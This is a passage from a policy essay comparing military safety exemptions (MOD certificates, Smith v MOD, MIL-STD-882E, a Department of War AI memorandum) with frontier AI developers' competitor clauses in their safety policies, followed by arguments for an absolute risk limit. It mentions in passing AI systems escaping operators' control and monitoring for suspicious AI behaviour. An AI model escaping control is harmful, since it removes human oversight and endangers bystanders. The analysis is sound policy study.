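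MOD also has its own safety regulations, and any exemption from them needs the explicit approval of the relevant regulator in the Defence Safety Authority (DSA). DSA regulates safety within MOD and investigates accidents, and it is separate from the part of the ministry that writes safety policy. *DSA 01.1 Regulations*, which predates the 2026 reform, distinguishes waivers, which cover a specific period or activity, from exemptions, which last indefinitely but are reviewed periodically. DSA's nuclear regulator used neither and instead required operators to get permission before starting an activity.

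MOD says that contractors who control an activity cannot normally benefit from a derogation, exemption or disapplication granted to defence, unless their contract specifically provides for it, and that they can still face prosecution. An AI developer with a defence contract therefore could not assume that the ministry's exception from a safety law also covered the developer's own work.

### An exemption certificate step by step

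Suppose an armoured vehicle exposes its crew to more vibration than the regulations allow, and the army cannot modify it before a deployment. The army can apply for an exemption certificate if the regulations give the Secretary of State the power to grant one. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex B* (2026) treats this as a last resort. The Secretary of State must be satisfied that the vehicle is required in the interests of national security, or that obeying the law would directly compromise operational capability.

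The application comes from a sponsor, meaning whoever would be answerable for the remaining risk or would benefit from the exemption. The sponsor must state which regulation the vehicle breaches and by how much, how many people it affects, and whether some face more danger than others. It must also describe what it has done to comply, what protection it will provide in the meantime, and how much money and time compliance would take. If it says compliance is too expensive, it must supply a cost-benefit analysis.

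Specialists, including the relevant DSA regulator, then examine the case, and the regulator recommends whether it should proceed. MOD describes consulting the civilian regulator, usually HSE, as best practice, though the law does not always require it. The director of defence safety and a senior manager of at least three-star rank (equivalent to a lieutenant general) must both endorse the application before it goes to the Secretary of State, who signs the certificate. If the Secretary of State refuses, the activity must stop until it complies or a new application succeeds.

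A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and the sponsor must still keep the risk to the crew ALARP and tolerable. The sponsor should not use the exemption to send out anyone whom a military doctor judges unfit for the task. If new medical evidence emerges, or the army starts using the vehicle differently, the sponsor must formally review the case and notify the Secretary of State if the original reasons may no longer hold. The Secretary of State can change or revoke the certificate at any time. To renew it, the sponsor must report how well the previous plan worked.

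These rules have some weaknesses. MOD allows more than five years for "valid reasons", which it does not list, and sets no limit on renewals. The minister who signs is also responsible for military capability, so the person deciding whether to set the law aside for the vehicle also has a reason to want it. The DSA regulator is independent of the sponsor but belongs to the same ministry. If MOD breaks safety law, HSE cannot prosecute it as it could a company. HSE can only issue notices or a formal censure, although individual officers and officials can be prosecuted.

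A government that wanted to relax a safety rule to stay ahead of a rival state in AI might well meet MOD's broad national security condition. It would still have to identify the people at risk, keep other protections in place and set an end date, and the danger posed by the rival would not make those requirements easier to meet.

### Combat immunity in Smith v Ministry of Defence

In English law, the doctrine of combat immunity frees soldiers from the ordinary duty of care while they are fighting, so nobody can sue for negligence over what they do then. If the doctrine also covered preparation for war, governments could use the prospect of a conflict to excuse almost any decision about equipment.

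The question reached the courts after British tanks in Iraq fired on one of their own by mistake, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring two other soldiers. The claimants argued that MOD should have fitted the tanks with devices to identify friendly vehicles and trained the crews better to recognise them. MOD asked for the claims to be dismissed without a trial, on grounds that included combat immunity. In *Smith and others (Appellants) v The Ministry of Defence (Respondent)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused by four votes to three and let the claims proceed to trial. It did not decide whether MOD had been negligent.

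Lord Hope, who gave the UK Supreme Court's majority judgment, confined the immunity to active operations against the enemy, including actual or imminent fighting. He reasoned that when officials decide what equipment to fit to a tank, "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". He adopted an earlier judge's view that the immunity should be narrow because it is an exception to the very old principle that a government cannot excuse a wrong merely by citing the interests of the state. He also insisted that courts must not impose unrealistic duties on people who make decisions about the battlefield.

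Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the claims unsuitable for a court. He doubted that judges could separate equipment failures from decisions made in battle, since the claimants also blamed a commander on the ground who knew about the other tanks and failed to pass this on. He compared the case with earlier ones in which judges had refused to hold the police liable to victims of crime, partly because they feared that liability would make officers too defensive to do their work.

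Combat immunity is an argument made in court after the event, and MOD now tells its staff that they cannot invoke it in advance to suspend the duty of care. The case concerned compensation for injured soldiers and the families of those killed. It was not directly about AI, but Lord Hope's reasoning applies to many decisions that people describe as wartime ones. A decision to release or buy an AI model is usually made in an office over weeks or months, so it is much more like equipping a tank than firing one, even if the model will eventually be used in war.

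### The American standard for accepting risk

In the American forces, too, only more senior people may accept larger risks. The forces' system safety standard is MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a defence procurement reference site, describes the September 2023 edition. The standard explains how to identify hazards and grade the risks, and a separate departmental instruction sets who may accept them. A presentation from the industry association NDIA (2015) quotes that instruction as it stood in January 2015. A programme manager could accept medium and low risks, but serious risks needed acceptance by a more senior executive, and high risks by the service's head of acquisition.

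Those officials all work in procurement and may be eager to deliver the system. The standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, therefore requires a representative of the users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This gives the people who will operate a weapon a say in how dangerous it may be to them, but bystanders have no such representative.

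An official must also accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. According to other NDIA slides, the acceptance applies to a particular system configuration, use and environment. If engineers change the system and the risk increases, somebody must accept it again. This would matter a great deal for AI, because developers update models often and an update can alter behaviour that earlier tests covered.

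### The Department of War's AI memorandum

The US Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense adopted in 2025, took a very different approach to AI. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, in which he described military AI as a race and ordered seven leading projects to demonstrate progress every month. One would give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another would develop AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

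Hegseth claimed that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was telling the department to accept some chance that its AI systems will do things nobody wanted. But he did not define the word, and since the passage was about speeding up a bureaucracy, he might have meant agreement between offices.

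Hegseth's position has a serious argument behind it, because soldiers may die for lack of a useful system that officials are still testing. MOD also tolerates more risk when a need is urgent. But its officers make that judgment about one activity at a time, whereas Hegseth made it once for the whole department, without estimating the risk of moving slowly or of moving quickly. Moving slowly may well be more dangerous than moving quickly for software that spots incoming drones, and less dangerous for an agent that helps choose targets.

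The claim also leaves out MOD's requirement that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the benefit of speed outweighs the danger, the danger may be tolerable but still not ALARP. A two-day test that catches a serious fault could be worth running even under competitive pressure.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may have meant that officials should remove whatever slows testing down, which might produce more of it, but the phrase "other policies" suggests that he counted testing and certification among the obstructive policies. A manager could cite the passage to justify either skipping a test or seeking a faster test range.

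To deal with such obstacles, Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board". It would meet monthly, could waive any requirement not set by statute, and could pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. On a plain reading, its waiver power covers the department's own instructions and standards, including the rules about who may accept a serious risk. Hegseth did not name any safety rule that he wanted waived.

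Hegseth also ordered the department to become able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which would make those rules harder to follow. If officials treated each new model as a new configuration under MIL-STD-882E, someone would have to assess its risk within a month and, if the risk had grown, accept that risk again. They could manage that for a writing assistant, but a model that runs part of a battle would need enough testing in that month to show how it behaves in conditions its developer never tried.

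Hegseth told the department to approach trade-offs involving risk "as if we were at war". This was his largest departure from the British rules, under which the wartime exception applies only when combat is under way or imminent. He also expected the race to last for the foreseeable future. If a race with no end in sight counts as time pressure, an exception meant for emergencies becomes the normal way of working. English case law does not bind the Pentagon, but Lord Hope's point about having time to think applies to a procurement programme in either country.

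The memorandum also shifted the burden of justification. Under MOD's procedure, the person who wants an exemption from a rule must justify it, whereas under Hegseth's orders, an office that refuses a request for data from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. He ordered measures of how quickly the projects deploy their systems, how widely people use them and how they affect missions, but no measure of accidents or failures.

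### Rules elsewhere

MOD published a separate directive on military AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It follows JSP 815 in making named senior officers responsible, in this case for how their organisations use AI. An AI system in British service comes under both the directive and the ordinary safety rules, including the duty to keep risks ALARP.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. MOD would call this a disapplication, but the Act does not require governments to put anything as good in its place. International law and any rules their own armed forces have apply instead. The exclusion depends on the use, so a company that sells one model to both an army and the public must still comply with the Act for its civilian customers.

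### The memorandum and the exemption rules compared

A short provision in a strategy document will contain less detail than a procedure written for safety staff, and the Barrier Removal Board could adopt stricter terms. The comparison below covers only what MOD and the Department of War committed to in writing.

| Question | MOD exemption certificate | Barrier Removal Board waiver |
|---|---|---|
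| Who bears the risk? | The sponsor must identify the people affected and any group in greater danger | No duty to identify them |
| Who signs? | The Secretary of State, after a regulator's recommendation and two senior endorsements | The board, which an under secretary sets up |
| For how long? | Normally five years at most | No time limit |
| What protection remains? | Controls that keep the risk ALARP and tolerable, plus the certificate's own conditions | Statutory requirements |
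| Who reviews it? | The sponsor when circumstances change, with the Secretary of State able to revoke | No reviewer named |

The first row matters more for AI than for most military equipment. The crew of a shaking vehicle are few and easy to list, and an army doctor can examine them. A faulty AI agent could endanger its operators, allied troops and civilians near a target, and perhaps people far from any battlefield if it escaped control. An official might be unable to list all these groups, which would be a reason to refer the decision to someone more senior.

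Scale partly explains why a minister signs in one case and a board in the other. A minister can read a few applications about vehicles and chemicals, but could not personally approve every change to software that developers update each month. A board is a reasonable solution if it sends the most serious cases upwards. The Department of War's board can escalate obstacles for others to remove, but Hegseth gave it no duty to escalate risks that it finds alarming.

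A fixed term would suit AI waivers, but five years would be far too long. A model may be obsolete within months, and a waiver written for one version could cover a successor with abilities that nobody considered when the board approved the waiver. Tying each waiver to a particular model and use would solve much of this problem without slowing the first deployment. American officials already do the same when they accept a risk under MIL-STD-882E.

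The memorandum removes a protection that MOD's rules do not address. AI companies often restrict how customers may use their models, and Hegseth ordered officials to buy models without any such limits on lawful military use. The department would then rely on the law and on whatever internal rules the board had left in place.

Review is the weakest part of the process in both countries. In Britain, the regulator who examines an application for an exemption belongs to the ministry that wants it, and can only make recommendations. In the United States, the under secretary who sets up the Barrier Removal Board also receives the monthly progress reports from the seven projects, and so has an interest in removing whatever slows them down.

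## The case for accepting more risk when rivals will not stop

A developer that wants rivalry to count in a safety decision can argue that its own caution would leave the public in more danger, because less careful companies would take its place. This argument concerns the public's overall safety, whereas an appeal based on lost sales would require the regulator to trade safety for money.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The company reasons that the danger to society depends on what several developers do, so "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to put safety measures in place and the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose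 its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the same reasoning to the company's existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the builders' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He argues that a careful company can make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Carefully built AI can also help defend against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

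Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the overall effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

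Most of these benefits come from having a strong and careful company, and few depend on any particular release. Anthropic could publish a safety technique or a risk analysis without selling its newest model, but it does need competitive products to fund its research and probably to attract recruits. Even if the world is safer with Anthropic in it, the company still has to decide whether a given model should come out in March or in May by comparing the results of releasing it with the results of holding it back.

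### The comparison in numbers

The rule is to release a model if the total risk to the world is lower with the release than without it. When the chances are small, the two sides are roughly:

*risk the release adds + rivals' risk after the release < rivals' risk if the developer holds back*

The case for release holds only if releasing the model reduces the risk from rivals by more than it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year if a careful developer held back its model, and that releasing it would add a 1% chance.

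| Decision | Developer's added risk | Rivals' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Release, and rivals become safer | 1% | 3.5% | About 4.5% |
| Release, and rivals do not change | 1% | 5% | About 6% |
| Release, and rivals hurry to catch up | 1% | 6% | About 7% |

To break even, the release has to reduce rivals' risk from 5% to about 4%. If the developer is unsure whether rivals would become safer, as in the second row, or stay the same, as in the third, it should release only if it thinks the better outcome is at least about twice as likely as the other. To judge those odds, it needs evidence about how competitors respond, which testing its own model will not provide. Whether restraint lets careless rivals take the lead is a disputed question of fact.

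The comparison can justify very large risks. The careful developer's 1% risk is fifty times HSE's yearly limit for large industrial accidents, so under HSE's scheme the release would need an exceptional reason. A supporter would reply that preventing a greater catastrophe is such a reason.

Developers also have more than two options. Suppose that six more weeks of work would cut the developer's added risk from 1% to 0.4%, but the delay would raise the risk from rivals from 3.5% to 3.6%. The total would then be about 4%. Immediate release, at 4.5%, is still safer than holding the model back for good, so a developer that compared only those two options would approve it and miss the safest choice. Applied properly, the total-risk rule is quite demanding, because it requires the developer to take any precaution that lowers its own risk by more than it raises everyone else's.

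### Marginal risk and its baselines

Companies usually discuss this subject in terms of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the whole chance of harm from the model, whatever anyone else does. Estimates of marginal risk normally treat rivals' behaviour as fixed, whereas the total-risk comparison also includes how a release changes that behaviour. A model can therefore have a small marginal risk and still make the world more dangerous by speeding up the race.

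Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from the company's own systems are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a competitor's model is unavoidable for one company, but a government might be able to remove it by regulating the competitor. A regulator should therefore be slower than a company to treat rivals' risk as fixed.

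There are several possible baselines:

- **The world without the model.** The developer asks what people could do with search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. Meta took roughly this approach in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.
- **A fixed date.** One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. To explain "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
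- **Models available now.** The developer asks what its model adds to those that competitors have already released.
- **Models expected soon.** The developer also counts what competitors are about to release, which it usually has to guess.

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a risk assessment. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2023, 3% with the models now on sale, and 4% with those that rivals will probably release next quarter. A new model would raise the chance to 4.2%. That is an increase of 3.2 percentage points over the 2023 baseline, 1.2 over today's, and 0.2 over next quarter's. If every company uses the latest baseline, each can call its own increase small while the total risk grows. This is critics' main objection to competitor clauses.

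The marginal-risk argument is stronger for some harms than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help, so releasing the second model may add almost no risk. But the risks of losing control of two companies' systems largely add up, because one system's escape from its operators would not prevent the other's. A developer could therefore have a good marginal-risk argument for relaxing a filter on chemistry questions and a poor one for releasing a model that it cannot reliably control.

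### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a promise about absolute risk, and it seemed to apply regardless of what other companies did.

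Anthropic originally allowed itself to loosen the restrictions in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) only in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself could help to stop it. Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2, published in October 2024, so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It said that it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

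The broader exception covered ordinary competition as well as emergencies, but Anthropic put it in a footnote. Williams and Freund say the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct people who understood it that way.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved towards promoting AI competitiveness. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve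 alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The last of these problems, an impossible safeguard, would remain even if rivals stopped racing. Under HSE's scheme, a developer could go ahead without such a safeguard only if its risk was below the upper limit. Anthropic's tests were ambiguous, which made it hard to tell whether its models were below any such limit.

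The new version also reversed the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, which it says will often be the case, because the old policy then kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one lets the company go ahead without them. The rule in Edwards did the opposite, counting doubt against the mine owner.

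Williams and Freund defend the change by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place in the field and its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and then used the exception, but this would have given it a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. Williams and Freund prefer that the company drop a promise it would not keep and explain why. This is a good argument for candour, but it depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing the risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

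### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The version now in force is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Its appendix on competitors covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
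- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument itself. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it does not promise to delay.

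In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, or when it cannot tell how careful its competitors are. One careless company near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the first two promises. This follows from the total-risk argument that pausing in those circumstances could make the world less safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it added wording to make clear that it remains free to pause, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

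The promises to delay also depend on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic ties the phrase to its threshold for automated research and development. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. This means AI is improving twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster. That clarification also limited when it has promised to delay.

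A model could therefore give dangerous help to a would-be terrorist without being "highly capable" in this sense. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its competitors do. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures against theft of the model.

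Anthropic must follow extra procedures when it relies on marginal risk. If it judges the risk from systems like its own to be high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, its next risk report must include the comparison, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in how the company is governed. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide by themselves.

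### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research and development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its work, not on anything its current models had shown. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the judgment about Mythos 5.2 covered only that model, while the statement to the regulator was about where the company's research was heading.

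Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers a set of planned measures. Anthropic is supposed to record all its critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than paid outside testers do. It must publish reports on all this and submit them to at least one external reviewer.

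It is less clear whether Anthropic must also delay anything. The appendix applies when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, so a decision based on expected models could be enough to trigger it. But Anthropic would still need clear evidence that its competitors were not close, or strong evidence that they were all careful. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

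Anthropic's business plan gives it a reason not to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October version of the company's filing to investors that it would not slow frontier development on its own. In his account, the plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic is trying hardest to bring about the same development that is meant to trigger extra caution.

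It is also hard for outsiders to tell when the threshold is met. METR, an evaluation organisation, saw a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the policy requires a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. When the gap is that small, the conclusion depends heavily on the company's judgment, and the public cannot see all the forecasts behind that judgment.

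### What other developers wrote

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. If another frontier developer develops or releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its remaining safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

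These conditions make the clause narrower than the general argument. OpenAI has to point to something a competitor has done, not just a fear that somebody might soon be careless. In the invented example above, OpenAI could use the clause if the total stayed at 5% or fell to 4.5%, but not if it rose to 6%. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival gets weaker as the rival gets worse. If a competitor released a model with no safeguards, almost any filter would meet the requirement.

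In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry, but its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the passage did not require the company to confirm what a rival had done or to announce a change. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

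Meta's 2025 framework had a subtler version of the same idea. Meta promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk enough. But once a rival's model makes the scenario possible, a new Meta model no longer "uniquely" enables it. A rival's careless release could therefore make it easier for Meta to continue, even without a clause that mentions competitors. Developers revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

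### Authoritarian states

The rival can also be a country. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The US Department of War's January memorandum relies on a similar fear when it treats military AI as a race.

This version of the argument adds the risk of deliberate harm. A careless company might cause an accident, but an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI might use it to dominate other countries or its own people. That government might also be careless, so its risk of accidents counts too. A developer that counted only accidents would therefore underestimate what a democracy could lose by falling behind.

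The two harms are hard to compare. Suppose that waiting six months would cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 3%, but raise the chance that an authoritarian state takes the lead in AI from 20% to 25%. Because waiting lowers the first risk by 2 percentage points and raises the second by 5, it is the better choice only for someone who thinks an authoritarian lead would be less than 40% as bad as the accident. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about waiting if they disagree about how bad it would be to live in a world led by that state.

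Fear of authoritarian states is a weak reason to hurry when the democracies have a long lead, and a much stronger one when the lead is short. If the democracies were so far ahead that a six-month delay would raise the authoritarian state's chances of taking the lead only from 20% to 20.5%, waiting would be better unless that outcome were more than four times as bad as the accident. Export controls on advanced chips may lengthen the democracies' lead and so make waiting less risky.

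Amodei wants democracies to slow down enough to manage the risks rather than go as fast as possible. He proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. His argument about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping, but he says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, without saying what evidence would convince it.

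### How the clauses differ from ALARP

| | Upper limit on risk | Outside judge | Duty to keep reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's scheme | Yes, save for exceptional reasons | HSE and the courts | Yes, until the cost would be grossly disproportionate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No numerical limit, but some protections that stay whatever rivals do | Reviewers who can criticise a decision but not forbid it | Public goals that are not binding, and an effort to match better safeguards elsewhere |
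| OpenAI, April 2025 clause | No fixed limit, but a change may not meaningfully raise overall risk | None in the clause | None in the clause, beyond staying more protective than the rival |

A supporter of the total-risk argument has a reason to reject an upper limit like HSE's. If rivals will impose a 5% risk whatever a careful developer does, a rule that stops only the careful developer protects nobody. But the argument still allows a company to promise never to add more than a certain amount of risk itself, however dangerous its rivals become. That promise would sometimes prevent the company from lowering the total risk, but the public would know how much risk it might add based on its own guesses about competitors.

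The lack of a duty to keep reducing risk is harder to defend. A rival's recklessness does not make a cheap test more expensive, and a two-day test will hardly change who leads the field. The total-risk argument excuses a developer only from precautions that would set it back enough to make the world less safe. A developer that used the argument to drop other precautions would increase the total risk for no safety reason.

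Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards partly fills this gap. It goes further than HSE in one respect, because HSE does not hold every firm to a standard that only a few have reached. But if no company has developed a safeguard, Anthropic has nothing to match, whereas ALARP requires duty holders to look for reasonably practicable improvements themselves. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have gone further at fairly low cost, for example by committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals regardless of what competitors do.

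Neither company's clause gives an outsider a veto. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's external reviewers, who may publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision. The trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, though according to Mowshowitz the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate. Until an outsider has that power, a developer that claims its rivals leave it no choice also decides whether that claim is true.

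## The case for a limit that competition cannot move

The opposing view is that every developer should stay below an absolute limit on the risk of catastrophe, however close or careless its rivals are. Below that limit, the developer can still weigh competition against further risk reduction, much as it would weigh lost sales under ALARP. Above it, the developer has to reduce the risk or do without the model.

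### What an upper limit is for

HSE does not allow activities in the top region, however valuable they are. A lead over rivals is one more benefit of an activity, and most of it goes to the company in the lead. The public gains from AI through better medicines or cheaper software, but it would get much the same gains if another company came first, perhaps a few months later. If a chemical company may not exceed the limit for the benefits of its product, it should not be allowed to exceed it to sell the product first.

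An exception for competition would also cover every release by the companies that the limit was supposed to restrain. Developers are at the frontier only by comparison with other developers, so they always have rivals.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but their principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A competitor clause instead lets a company compare itself with a less careful one.

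The best objection to a fixed limit is that HSE's own scheme allows risks above the limit for "exceptional reasons", and preventing a greater catastrophe is surely one. The airline comparison does not rebut this objection, because an airline that skips maintenance does nothing to stop its rivals' planes from crashing, whereas a careful AI developer may claim that its release makes the whole industry safer.

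However, the reply justifies much less than the developers' clauses allow. A developer would have to show that this release, at this time, prevents a greater harm. MOD's examples of exceptional circumstances, such as imminent combat, are similarly specific. Rivalry has lasted for years and has no end in sight, so it is normal for the industry and cannot by itself be an exceptional circumstance.

### People who never agreed to the risk

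Soldiers know their job is dangerous, and their commanders train and equip them for it. Workers are paid and can resign, though a miner with no other job on offer may not feel free to. HSE tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers but only 1 in 10,000 for the public.

The worst risks of a frontier model fall on people who have no connection with the company that built it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in a pandemic that somebody engineered with one. The farmer did not agree to this risk, receives no wage for it, cannot resign, and may gain little from the model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint at a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, describing the rapid spread of AI as an experiment on our own societies, "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses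 Safety, Human Rights*).

A developer can reply that rivals' models already expose the farmer to risk. If the developer holds back, the farmer still has not consented to anything and may be in more danger.

Williams and colleagues describe a legal problem that tests this reply. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that its own failure made no difference, because the other four would have caused the disease anyway. Some courts would still hold all five liable. By the same reasoning, one developer endangering people does not give another permission to do so.

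The analogy fits a developer that only adds to the danger. It fits less well if the release would reduce the total risk, since leaving out the masks did not protect anyone at the mines. But the developer then needs evidence that the release leaves the people it endangers better off, and cannot rely on the fact that they were already in danger.

Consent cannot settle where the limit should be, because nobody can ask eight billion people individually, and societies routinely impose small risks, such as those from traffic and power stations, on people who object. The argument from consent does support a stricter limit for bystanders than for volunteers, and some public say in the decision. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation that published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), had already proposed making public support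 a condition. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Industrial safety depends heavily on what people do after an accident. The MOD introduced its system of named duty holders after an aircraft was lost, and the miner's widow in Edwards could sue. If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, or people permanently lost control of AI systems, there might be nobody left to improve the rules or to receive compensation.

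Cost-benefit analysis handles the risk of human extinction badly because it works with averages. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same average death toll as the certain loss of 80 million. But after losing 80 million people, the world could recover, and later generations would still be born. Extinction would rule out both, so counting only average deaths understates how bad the 1% risk is.

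A small annual risk accumulates over time. If a society runs a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe every year, the chance that it happens within 70 years is about 50%. At HSE's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over the same period is about 0.7%. The cumulative chance matters because a firm can pay for the damage from an ordinary accident and carry on, but even one irreversible catastrophe would be permanent.

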